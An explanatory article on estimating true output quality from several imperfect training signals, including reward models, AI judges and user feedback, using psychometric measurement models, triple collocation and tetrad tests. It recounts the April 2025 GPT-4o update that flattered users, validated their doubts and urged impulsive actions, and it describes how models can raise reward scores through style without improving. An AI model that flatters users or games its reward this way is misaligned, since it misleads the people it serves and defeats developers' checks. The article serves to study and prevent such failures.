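# Estimating true quality from several imperfect training signals

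## Why quality has to be inferred, and the basic model

Developers train and select language models by scoring their outputs, meaning the answers, summaries or programs that the models write. They want to score how good an output really is, but they can't measure that directly, so they use substitutes: ratings by people, scores from models that imitate those ratings, judgments from other language models, and records of what users do. Each substitute is sometimes too high for a bad output or too low for a good one. Estimating true quality from several imperfect signals means combining such scores into one number that follows quality more closely than the separate scores do. The statistical tools come from psychology, where researchers developed them more than a century ago to measure abilities that no single test captures. In their vocabulary, *latent quality*, written Q, is the property to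 be estimated, and a *signal* is any observed score or label that counts as evidence of it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI added a new signal to the training of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and withdrew the resulting version within days. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. They involved user feedback, fresher data, and memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. As part of the work on feedback, OpenAI turned users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers into an additional reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. This was reasonable to try because, as OpenAI notes, a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

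Before launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed test sets run on each candidate model. The small number of users who tried it in an A/B test also seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers who talk with each candidate said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were mainly worried about tone and style and did not mention sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy either. OpenAI had to choose, and it trusted the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions.

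The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company tried to soften the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours.

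OpenAI's early assessment was that each change may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding it in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the thumbs data probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. The company reported no experiment isolating the effect of the thumbs data, so the episode does not prove that this signal caused the sycophancy. OpenAI was blunter in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025): "we focused too much on short-term feedback".

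The thumbs data carried information about quality, but a training mix that included them still produced a worse model. The A/B test was also a weaker check than it must have seemed at the time. OpenAI's A/B metrics include thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so the test reflected much the same preference for agreeable answers that had just entered the training signal. A model that had learned to please users would do well on both. The expert testers were a different kind of observer, and their evidence contradicted the A/B results.

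### The signals, and how scores steer a model

Human raters score outputs or, very often, pick the better of two, because comparing two answers is easier than writing an ideal one. Ratings are expensive, and training needs far more scores than people can supply. Developers therefore train a *reward model*, which learns from human preferences to score outputs. Its scores then serve as a training target.

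Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual construction. One takes a pretrained language model, replaces its last layer with one that outputs a single number r, and adjusts the whole so that the response people preferred tends to get the higher number. The link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B as

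$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}.$$

A response that leads by one point has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that leads by two points has an 88% chance. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so a reward-model score has no natural zero, and adding ten points to every response would not change any of the probabilities.

An *AI judge* is a language model prompted to rate or compare outputs in place of a person. It is much cheaper than a human rater, but Liu and colleagues treat its verdicts as a substitute for human comparisons that adds its own biases. Usage metrics record behaviour, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings or patterns of use in an A/B test. A program can often check answers in mathematics and code, so developers can reward correctness directly. Liu and colleagues point out that even these checks usually cover a narrow part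 of quality, since a test suite doesn't measure, for example, whether an explanation was helpful or its tone appropriate.

Developers use scores in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, each response is scored, and the model's parameters are updated to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, this shifts everything the model writes toward whatever the score rewards. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model because they know the score is imperfect. In *best-of-n*, they leave the parameters unchanged, draw n outputs for the same prompt, and keep the one with the highest score. Both methods need a single number per output, so when there are several signals, developers must choose a rule for combining them into one *aggregate score*, typically a weighted sum.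 The weights matter as much as the choice of signals. According to OpenAI's account of the April update, the old primary signal was still included but had lost influence.

### The measurement equation

To choose weights sensibly one needs a statement of how each signal relates to quality. The simplest useful one is a straight line plus error:

$$S_j = a_j + \lambda_j Q + e_j$$

In words, signal j = offset + loading × Q + error. Q and the error vary from output to output, while each signal's offset and loading stay fixed.

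The *offset* $a_j$ is the average score that the signal gives to an output of average quality. A lenient rater has a high offset. The *loading* $\lambda_j$ is how much the signal changes, on average, when latent quality Q rises by one unit. A signal with a loading of zero contains no information about Q. The *error* $e_j$ is the difference between the actual score and the score predicted from the offset, the loading and Q. Suppose a rater uses a seven-point scale with an offset of 4 and a loading of 0.8. An output one unit above average in quality should get 4.8. If it gets 5.5, the error is 0.7.

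Q has no natural scale, so its units have to be chosen. The usual convention gives Q a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so one unit is one standard deviation of quality. *On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (Millimet and Paloyo, 2026) sets out the same equation for economic indices and describes another convention, which is to fix one signal's loading at 1 so that Q takes on that signal's units.

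Error in this model includes consistent biases as well as random slips, such as a tired rater's mistake or a misplaced click. A steady preference for long or agreeable answers counts as error if length and agreement are not part of what the developer means by quality. The thumbs data of April 2025 plausibly had a positive loading and an error that rose with agreeableness. Repeating the measurement would not have averaged that error away.

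The basic model assumes that the error has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated with Q, but this can fail. A scale with a maximum score compresses the scores of the best outputs, so their errors tend to be negative. Millimet and Paloyo list a similar pull toward the middle in self-reported earnings and grade point averages. The model also assumes that quality causes the scores. If a developer instead defines quality as a sum of measured parts, the signals determine quality and need not correlate with each other.

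*Reliability* is the share of a score's variance that comes from latent quality:

$$\text{reliability}_j = \frac{\lambda_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q)}{\lambda_j^2\,\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(e_j)}$$

Reliability runs from 0, for pure noise, to 1, for a score that follows Q exactly. It depends on the set of outputs as well as on the signal. If every output is about equally good, Var(Q) is small and even a careful rater has low reliability.

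The remaining assumption is *conditional independence*, which means that once quality is fixed, knowing one signal's error doesn't help predict another's. Among outputs of exactly the same quality, a high mark from the human rater should not make a high mark from the AI judge more likely. Across outputs of different quality, the two marks will still rise and fall together, but only because both depend on Q. This is a strong assumption for AI training signals because a reward model learns from human ratings. If the raters favor long answers, the reward model will probably have learned to score them higher too.

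### What averaging can do

Take three signals, each with a loading of 1, and let Q and each of the three errors have a variance of 1. One signal alone has a reliability of 1/(1 + 1) = 0.50, so half of what it records is noise. Now average the three. Leaving the offsets aside, the mean is

$$\bar S = Q + \frac{e_1 + e_2 + e_3}{3}.$$

Averaging the three signals leaves Q unchanged, since each contains the same Q, but the errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent, their variances add to 3, and dividing the sum by 3 divides its variance by 9, leaving an error variance of 3/9 = 1/3. The reliability of the mean is therefore 1/(1 + 1/3) = 0.75. With n such signals it is n/(n + 1), or about 0.91 for ten.

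This gain depends entirely on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that they have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all three signals favour agreeable answers. The error variance of the mean is then 2/3 and its reliability only 0.60, and adding more signals of the same sort would never raise it above 0.67. Yet any two signals would now correlate at 0.75, compared with 0.50 when errors are independent, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of accuracy would become more confident even though the average had become less reliable. Millimet and Paloyo regard correlated errors as probably the norm in economic data.

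A plain average is the right choice only if the signals are also about equally good. Millimet and Paloyo give an example of two signals with error variances of 0.5 and 4. The better one has a reliability of 0.67 by itself, but averaging it with the worse one lowers that to 0.47. The weights that maximise reliability, about 0.89 on the better signal and 0.11 on the worse, raise it only slightly, to 0.69. Principal component analysis, a popular automatic method, picks the weights that capture the most variance. Because noise adds variance, applying this method to the raw scores gives the noisier signal nearly four times the weight of the better one. Putting both signals on a common scale first reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

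### Where the method comes from

The British psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the core of this approach in two 1904 papers. Revelle (2014), in *Charles Spearman*, credits the first paper with splitting an observed score into a true score and an error, and with using parallel tests to measure reliability. The second introduced factor analysis, a family of methods that explains the correlations among many scores using a few latent variables.

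Spearman faced a similar problem in the second paper, *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*. He wanted to know how intelligence relates to the ability to tell apart tones, weights and shades, but he had no direct measure of intelligence. At a village school in Berkshire, he used several rankings of the same children instead. One reflected how bright they seemed to their teachers. For common sense out of school, he asked the oldest child to rank her schoolmates, then asked the second oldest, arranging for one to come in as the other left so that their lists would be as independent as possible.

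Agreement between such lists is useful because it can stand in for a reliability that nobody can observe. In the example of three equally noisy signals with independent errors, any two correlate at exactly 0.50, which is also the reliability of each. Spearman used this to remove the effect of measurement error from a correlation between two qualities p and q:

$$r_{pq} = \frac{r_{p'q'}}{\sqrt{r_{p'p''}\; r_{q'q''}}}$$

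In the formula for the corrected correlation between p and q, the numerator is the average correlation between the imperfect measurements of p and those of q. The denominator is the square root of the product of two correlations, one between repeated measurements of p and the other between repeated measurements of q. If the observed correlation is 0.30 and repeated measurements correlate at 0.50 for both p and q, the corrected correlation is 0.60.

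Spearman recognized that measurements of one quality may agree partly because they have "the same constant fallacies". Their agreement then overstates their reliability, and the correction comes out too small. He recommended also using a second formula, which relies on pooled measurements and is less affected by this problem, and comparing the results.

### Two difficulties

Spearman's constant fallacies are part of a wider problem, which is that the data may not determine Q. A quantity is *identifiable* when the distribution of the observed data, together with the model's assumptions, leaves only one possible value for it. Two signals are too few to identify their reliabilities, because a correlation of 0.50 between them fits both a pair with reliabilities of 0.50 each and a perfect signal paired with one whose reliability is 0.25. Three signals are enough if conditional independence holds.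 But they identify only whatever they have in common, so if all three favour agreeable answers, the estimated "quality" will include some agreeableness. More data from the same signals would only estimate that mixture more precisely.

The other difficulty is that optimisation changes the data. A developer estimates loadings and error variances on a set of outputs called the *reference distribution*, usually written by the model before training. Training on the aggregate score, or using it to pick the best of n outputs, then favours outputs with high errors. Liu and colleagues note that the optimised model may also write responses that were rare or absent in the data behind the reward model, where nobody has checked how well the score follows quality. The 0.75 in the worked example holds for the outputs on which it was measured, and the equation doesn't show that it still holds after a model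 has trained on the average.

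## Defining the quality and auditing the signals

A model fitted to three signals can estimate only what the signals have in common. Before fitting one, a developer should define the quality that all three are meant to measure, then check how each score is produced and what else affects it.

### Effects of a quality, or parts of it

Suppose two graders mark answers for correctness. A more correct answer tends to get a higher mark from both, so the marks are effects of one underlying quality. This is a *reflective* model, and the measurement equation in the previous section is an example. Now suppose the developer wants answers to be correct and also short. Shortness is a second goal, and no hidden "goodness" produces both. The overall target V is something the developer constructs from correctness C and brevity B:

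$$V = w_C\,C + w_B\,B$$

This is a *formative* index, in which the parts make up the whole. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research*, would call this version a composite, because the weights define V exactly. Other formative models add a term for unmeasured causes.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine dropping a score. Dropping one of the correctness graders makes the estimate of correctness noisier, whereas dropping brevity changes what is being estimated. Scores that are effects of one quality must also correlate with each other, as Millimet and Paloyo note, but correlation doesn't establish that scores are effects of one quality. Kruasom warns that scores can correlate because they share a method or wording, and that a well-fitting factor model doesn't prove that a common cause exists.

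A factor model also can't determine how much brevity should count toward quality. Suppose two correctness graders' marks correlate at 0.60, and each correlates at −0.20 with a brevity score because fuller answers are more often right. A one-factor model reproduces all three correlations exactly, with loadings of 0.77 on the graders and −0.26 on brevity. Used to estimate quality, the model would treat brevity as a mild fault. On other prompts, where rambling answers are more often wrong, the −0.20 might become +0.20, and the same procedure would reward brevity, even though the developer wanted short answers in both cases. People have to decide how much brevity matters relative to correctness, because the loadings only describe how the two happen to go together in the data.

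It makes sense to estimate correctness from its graders, measure brevity by word count, and combine the two with weights chosen openly. A developer who trains on correctness plus brevity with equal weights has also chosen how much correctness to trade for brevity, perhaps without noticing.

The definition of quality also determines what counts as error. Campbell and Fiske (1959) observed in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that a response habit one tester wants to exclude may be the trait another wants to measure. Similarly, a company that wants a pleasant assistant could count an agreeable tone as part of quality.

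### Four questions for each signal

A developer auditing the signals asks the same four questions about each one. What process produces the score? What affects the score besides the intended quality? Which other signals, if any, does it derive from? How easily could a model raise the score without improving? The table gives typical answers, which the developer would replace with findings about their own signals.

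| Signal | What produces the score | What else moves it | Which signal it derives from | How a model could raise it without improving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | A person reads one answer or compares two, often without checking every claim | Lists, formatting, references that look real, agreement with the reader | None, unless raters see a model's verdict first | Fairly easily through style, less easily where raters can check the claims |
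| Reward model | A network imitates past human choices | Whatever moved the raters, sometimes more strongly, and also jargon and vagueness | Human ratings | Very easily, since training can try many answers against it |
| AI judge | A language model follows a grading prompt | Markdown, length, the order of the answers, reluctance to reject | Partly human ratings, if its developer trained it on them | Easily, sometimes by formatting alone |
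| Usage metrics | Users click, reply, give a thumbs-up or come back | Anger, curiosity, temptation, flattery | None directly, but users and raters may share tastes | Easily once live users respond to it, by provoking or pleasing them |

The column on derivation matters most when someone wants to count signals as independent evidence. A reward model trained on thousands of ratings averages out many of the raters' random errors but keeps their consistent biases, so its score may be steadier than one rater's and still be wrong about the same answers. The model and the raters agree partly because the model learned from their ratings.

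### Length, style and agreement

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, traced this inheritance in four open reward models. They examined 2,500 human comparisons from the data all four were trained on. When only one of two answers had a list-like structure, people chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

The team then built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, for five features, and the majority verdict served as the human preference. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure. Averaged over the features, a feature's presence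 correlated at −0.12 with human choices and at +0.36 with a reward model's.

The reward models and human raters mostly agree in preferring structured answers, but this is weak evidence that such answers are better, because the models learned from labels with the same bias. A list can still make an answer easier to use. On jargon, a slight bias in the labels seems to have become a strong preference in the models, so the models have errors that the raters don't. The tests cover only single-turn questions in English.

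Studies differ on how much people favor answers that agree with them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, people chose the sycophantic version only about half the time, while AI judges chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. Yet participants in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, in both hypothetical and live exchanges. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), users gave an objective assistant a mean respect rating of 3.66, against 4.47 for a strongly sycophantic one, and were less satisfied with the objective assistant than with any other version. One possible explanation is that the raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* judged answers to someone else's question, whereas in live conversations the flattery was aimed at the rater. If so, paid raters and users make different errors, and a developer should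 audit them separately.

AI judges vary widely in how much they favor markdown. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, so the correct verdict was a tie. The bias score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose, so it ranges from −1 to 1. It was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of the pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges did so 73–97% of the time. The gap is wide, though the human sample is very small.

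Padding an answer gave less uniform results. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer version, with a score of 0.44, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the shorter one, at −0.12. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when human annotators saw a tie and the judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. Soumik found that the order of the answers had almost no effect, but the judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer in every language. The two papers tested different judges on different material, so a published bias figure is a poor substitute for testing one's own judge in the languages that users speak.

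Such tests have to hold other features constant. For every bias except length, *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) keeps only comparisons in which the rejected answer is at most twice as long as the chosen one. Otherwise, the results of a test for, say, concrete detail could reflect a preference for long answers.

Judges can also be too lenient. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested them on feedback about 366 incorrect high-school programs. They recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught under 25% of the invalid. If half of a batch were invalid, such a judge would approve more than 85% of it. Adding human raters won't always help, because fake references and rich formatting sway both people and AI judges, according to work cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026).

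### Engagement and stated preference on Twitter

Usage metrics come from people who were not trying to rate quality. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2021) builds a latent-variable model of how much users value Twitter notifications. It points out that people may reply to a post because it made them angry, or click on it just to find out what it is. Some mark a tweet as a favourite to bookmark it or to end a conversation.

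An experiment in February 2023 compared Twitter's ranking, which relied on predicted engagement, with what users said they wanted. In total, 806 users in the United States took part 1,730 times over four waves. Each time, the researchers collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown the user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The user then went through the tweets in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

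Users rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher than those in the chronological timeline, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Of the algorithm's political tweets, 62% expressed anger and 46% hostility toward the opposing political side, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological timeline. Engagement carries some information about what people want, but the amount, and apparently even the direction, depends on the topic. The experiment compared whole timelines, so it doesn't give a loading for a single click or reply.

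The researchers also re-ranked each user's roughly 20 tweets by stated preference. This timeline was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other side. It reduced hostility toward the reader's own side but not toward opponents. If a platform's definition of quality includes exposure to opposing views, stated preference is also a flawed measure of it. A platform choosing among thousands of tweets instead of 20 might do better.

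The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) ranks preferences that users set explicitly as the most robust evidence, but notes that only a fraction of users set any. Surveys can be more representative, though they also reach few people. For an AI assistant, a thumbs-up falls between a click and a survey answer, because the user means it as a judgment but makes it quickly and often right after being pleased.

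### Spotting a method effect

Some of the errors an audit leads us to suspect will show in the scores themselves. One sign is that ratings of separate traits correlate too highly. In 1920 the psychologist E. L. Thorndike found a correlation of 0.63 between ratings of teachers' intelligence and ratings of their voices. He attributed this to a *halo effect*, in which a general impression influences every rating. But a high correlation might also mean that the two traits really do go together. To distinguish these explanations, Campbell and Fiske proposed measuring at least two traits by at least two methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

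Here is an illustrative matrix for two qualities, correctness and clarity, each scored by human raters and by an AI judge. The figures in brackets are correlations between a score and a repeat of the same measurement.

| | Human: correctness | Human: clarity | Judge: correctness | Judge: clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human: correctness | (0.73) | | | |
| Human: clarity | 0.35 | (0.73) | | |
| Judge: correctness | 0.48 | 0.19 | (0.86) | |
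| Judge: clarity | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.64 | (0.86) |

The judge's and human raters' scores for the same quality correlate at 0.48, for both correctness and clarity. This is well above zero and above the 0.19 correlation between different qualities scored by different methods, so both methods measure something specific to each quality. However, the judge's correctness score correlates more strongly with its own clarity score (0.64) than with the human correctness score (0.48). The method effect is the increase in the correlation between the two qualities when the same method scores both. For the judge, the correlation rises from 0.19 to 0.64, while for the human raters it rises only to 0.35.

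These numbers follow from a simple model in which true correctness and true clarity correlate at 0.40. In the judge's marks, 36% of the variance comes from the quality being marked, 50% from a general impression of the answer and 14% from noise. The correlation between its two marks is then 0.36 × 0.40 + 0.50 = 0.64. For the human raters, the shares are 64%, 9% and 27%. The judge's marks are more consistent than the raters' when the marking is repeated (0.86 against 0.73). But this reference defines reliability as the share of variance due to latent quality, which is only 0.36 for the judge and 0.64 for the raters. A developer who ran each method twice and kept the more consistent one would therefore choose the judge, the less reliable of the two.

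Campbell and Fiske's own examples were often worse. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, nearly as high as the correlation between repeated ratings of either trait. Ratings of courtesy correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. *Evaluating Persona Consistency in LLM User Simulators Without External Reference Annotations* (2026) applied the approach to language models, with more encouraging results. It ran 360 such tests on traits like respectfulness and creative imagination. Different methods agreed significantly on the same trait in 99% of the tests, but that agreement was higher than the correlations between different traits measured by one method in only 71%.

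The correlations in the matrix are misleading when methods share an error. Suppose the human and AI impressions in the example were the same, such as a liking for tidy formatting. Every correlation between a human mark and a judge's mark would rise by 0.21, so agreement on the same quality would go from 0.48 to 0.69 and look like an improvement. But the correlation between different qualities would also rise, from 0.19 to 0.40, so the gap between the two would stay at 0.29. This is why Campbell and Fiske look at the gap rather than the level. The gap is misleading too if the shared error affects only one quality, for instance when fake references raise the correctness marks from both the human and the judge but don't change the clarity marks.

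They also described independence as a matter of degree. Agreement between very similar methods shows reliability, meaning repeatability, while agreement between very different ones is evidence of validity. A reward model is a fairly similar method to the raters who trained it, but a program that runs the code differs much more from a rater.

### What counts as evidence of validity

*Validity* is the extent to which a score measures what its user intends it to measure. Milli and colleagues take five kinds of evidence for validity from a standard handbook of educational and psychological testing and apply them to platforms. The same kinds of evidence apply to scores for AI answers with little change.

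Evidence from content shows whether the signals cover the quality being claimed. If they all measure correctness, their average can't support a claim about helpfulness, however precise it is. Evidence about cognitive processes comes from studying how raters reach their ratings. A developer could ask them to think aloud to find out whether they checked a claim or judged the answer by its appearance. Evidence from internal structure shows whether the signals relate to each other as theory predicts. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is one way to test this.

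A score should also relate to outside variables as expected, for example by predicting the verdicts of experts who had no part in making it. Milli and colleagues refused to judge their measure of value by engagement because they had built it to differ from engagement. OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update was weak evidence of this kind. The last kind of evidence is the consequences of using the score. If complaints rise after a platform starts optimising it, the score needs revision.

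Some useful tests don't require knowing an answer's true quality. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (2026) borrows from economists who ask people what they would pay for things that have no market price. The economists can't check the stated amounts, but they can check whether people value a larger good at least as highly as a smaller one it contains. Likewise, a correctness score should fall when someone adds a factual error to an answer and stay the same when someone removes the bullet points. A score that fails either test is wrong, even if no one knows the right value.

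Asking an AI judge the same question a hundred times measures only how repeatable its answers are. The results may not hold for the next version of the judge, so a developer should repeat the audit whenever the underlying model changes.

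## Estimating quality from numerical scores

Suppose a developer has three signals for the same outputs: a human rating, a reward-model score, and a usage metric such as how often users continue the conversation after an answer. The developer has audited the signals and concluded that one quality drives them all. The signals correlate as follows.

| | Reward model | Usage |
|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 0.56 | 0.28 |
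| Reward model | | 0.32 |

If the errors are independent, these three correlations are enough to work out how closely each signal follows quality and how much weight it should get.

### From correlations to loadings

Standardizing each signal to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the same scale as Q, removes the offsets and makes each signal's loading, λ, equal to its correlation with Q. The squared loading, λ², is the signal's reliability, and the remaining variance, 1 − λ², is error. If the errors are independent, two signals correlate only because both depend on Q, so their correlation is the product of their loadings.

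Two signals therefore give one equation for two unknowns, while a third adds one unknown and two equations. With the human rating as signal 1, the reward model as 2 and usage as 3, the equations are

$$r_{12}=\lambda_1\lambda_2,\qquad r_{13}=\lambda_1\lambda_3,\qquad r_{23}=\lambda_2\lambda_3.$$

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels λ₂ and λ₃:

$$\lambda_1^2=\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}=\frac{0.56\times 0.28}{0.32}=0.49$$

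The human rating has a loading of 0.7, and the same steps give 0.8 for the reward model and 0.4 for usage. Ratios give the same result. Usage has a correlation of 0.32 with the reward model and 0.28 with the human rating, so the loadings of the reward model and the human rating must also be in the ratio 8 to 7. Their product is 0.56, so the loadings are 0.8 and 0.7.

A set of p signals gives p(p−1)/2 correlations from which to estimate p loadings, so at least three signals are needed. With three, a solution also requires all the loadings to be nonzero, as Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 (cited in Cox, 2022, *Weak Identification in Low-Dimensional Factor Models with One or Two Factors*).

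Geophysicists use the same algebra under the name *triple collocation*. *Triple collocation* (Vogelzang and Stoffelen) dates the method to Stoffelen's 1998 work on satellite wind measurements, which used buoys and a weather model as the other two sources. *Extended triple collocation* (McColl, Vogelzang and colleagues, 2014) derives the formula above for the correlation between an instrument and the unknown truth. Users of the method try to keep the three sources separate. *Distilling deep optical flow stereo methods to retrieve dense three-dimensional wind fields* (2026) leaves one well-known weather record out of its triplet because that record already includes data from two of the other systems. Similarly, a reward model trained on the human ratings used here would not be a separate source, so we assume here that it was trained on ratings from other people with different tastes.

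### What the correlations leave open

The zero point and scale of Q are conventions, so an estimate of 1.2 means only that quality is 1.2 standard deviations above the average of the reference distribution. A developer who fits the model separately to easy and hard prompts can't compare the two sets of estimates, because each set has its own zero.

The formula gives only the squares of the loadings, so their signs are also undetermined. A "badness" variable on which all three signals load negatively would reproduce the correlations equally well. The usual solution is to require a positive loading from a signal that people trust. *AGORA* (Ahn, 2026), a method for combining AI judges, requires a positive loading from every judge.

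The correlations also don't prove that the common factor is quality. *CARE* (2026), another method for combining AI judges, allows for several common factors and, in one version, treats the strongest one as quality. *CARE* notes that this works well when most of what the judges share reflects quality, which is an assumption about the judges.

With three signals, the fit is also perfect by construction. The loadings 0.7, 0.8 and 0.4 multiply back to exactly 0.56, 0.28 and 0.32, whether or not the errors are independent. If the human rating and the reward model shared an error with a covariance of 0.20, true loadings of 0.56, 0.64 and 0.50 would produce the same three correlations, so a developer could not tell the two cases apart from the correlations alone. The only possible warning sign is an impossible estimate, such as a loading above 1.

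### What a fourth signal can test

Add an AI judge that correlates at 0.42 with the human rating, 0.48 with the reward model and 0.24 with usage. There are now six correlations and only four loadings, and the developer can calculate the human rating's reliability from three different pairs of partners:

- reward model and usage: 0.56 × 0.28 / 0.32 = 0.49
- reward model and judge: 0.56 × 0.42 / 0.48 = 0.49
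- usage and judge: 0.28 × 0.42 / 0.24 = 0.49

The answers agree, as they must if one factor and independent errors explain everything. Written without the divisions, this agreement is the *tetrad condition*:

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24}=r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

All three products here equal 0.134. Any two of the equalities imply the third, so four signals provide two independent checks.

Suppose the reward model and the judge correlate at 0.60 instead of 0.48, perhaps because both like long answers. The middle product rises to 0.168 and the other two stay at 0.134. The higher product contains two correlations, so the problem is either between the reward model and the judge or between the human rating and usage. The reward model's reliability also comes out at 0.64 or 0.80, depending on which two other signals are used to estimate it. McColl and colleagues found a similar discrepancy when they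 swapped one satellite product for another. The estimates for the buoys and the weather model should have stayed the same, but they shifted by more than sampling error could explain.

In a sample, the products will differ somewhat by chance. *Algebraic Factor Analysis* describes the standard test, which divides the difference between two products by its standard error and rejects the model if the result is too large, with a stricter threshold for testing several differences. The test is not sensitive here. With 500 outputs and roughly normal scores, the difference between the last two products has a standard error of about 0.020. The discrepancy of 0.034 is only about 1.7 standard errors, so a developer would miss it more often than not.

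Passing the test doesn't prove there is a single factor, either. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012) points out that the equalities also hold when three signals reflect one latent variable and the fourth reflects another. The human rating, reward model and judge could all measure correctness while usage measured entertainment, and the products would still match. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) stresses that the condition relies on linear relationships, so the test can also fail without any shared error. For example, a usage metric that levels off for very good answers might cause a failure.

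### Turning loadings into weights

Dividing a standardised signal by its loading λ gives a noisy estimate of Q with error variance ψ/λ², where ψ is the signal's own error variance. To combine independent estimates, one weights each by the inverse of its error variance, λ²/ψ. Since each estimate is the signal divided by λ, the weight on the signal itself is proportional to λ/ψ.

There is one more piece of information, which is that outputs in the reference distribution have a mean quality of 0 and a variance of 1. This pulls the estimate toward 0, as it should, because a very high score is usually partly luck. It adds 1 to the denominator:

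$$\hat Q=\frac{\sum_j(\lambda_j/\psi_j)\,S_j}{1+\sum_j\lambda_j^2/\psi_j}$$

In the example, leaving the AI judge aside again, the denominator is 1 + 0.96 + 1.78 + 0.19 = 3.93.

| Signal | Loading λ | Error variance ψ | λ/ψ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 0.70 | 0.51 | 1.37 | 0.35 |
| Reward model | 0.80 | 0.36 | 2.22 | 0.57 |
| Usage | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.12 |

This weighted combination has the smallest mean squared error of any linear combination. Its reliability is 2.93/3.93, or about 0.75, compared with 0.64 for the reward model alone. A plain average of the three standardised signals reaches only 0.68 because it gives usage the same weight as the others. Averaging only the human rating and the reward model reaches 0.72. Principal component analysis, which Millimet and Paloyo warn against for this purpose, reaches 0.71. It would give usage about three-quarters of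 the reward model's weight, while the best ratio is about a fifth.

When signals are in their original units, the size of a signal's error isn't enough to set its weight. McColl and colleagues found that one satellite product had larger errors than another in one wind direction but seemed to follow the true wind more closely, because it responded more strongly to changes in it. They note that this result may be an artefact of their error model. A human rater who uses the whole scale could also have larger errors than one who stays near the middle and still deserve more weight.

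### When equal weights do as well

The weights in the table are calculated from the true loadings, but a developer has only estimates. With 100 outputs and roughly normal scores, the standard errors of the three estimated loadings are about 0.12, 0.13 and 0.10. With 500 outputs, they fall to about 0.05 or 0.06. McColl and colleagues cite a recommendation of roughly 500 samples for triple collocation, and they warn that outliers can badly distort the covariances used to estimate the loadings.

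Suppose that 100 outputs give a correlation of 0.21 between the human rating and usage instead of 0.28, which is off by less than one standard error, and that the other two correlations are exactly right. The estimated loading of the reward model rises to 0.92, and the weights become 0.13, 0.84 and 0.05. The developer would overestimate the reliability of this weighted score as 0.87. Its true reliability is 0.70, barely better than the plain average, so the sampling error has removed most of the gain from weighting.

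Forecasters have known this problem for decades as the *forecast combination puzzle*. Plain averages of several forecasts often beat combinations with supposedly optimal weights. *Model Averaging and its Use in Economics* (2017) reports that Smith and Wallis explained the puzzle by showing that when the best weights are nearly equal, estimating them adds more error than it removes. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) notes that the estimated weights can even be further from the best ones than equal weights are. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) adds that the possible gain is often small. For example, if the three loadings were 0.65, 0.70 and 0.75, perfect weights would give a reliability of 0.749 and the plain average 0.743. Weights estimated from a few hundred outputs would not be accurate enough to guarantee that improvement.

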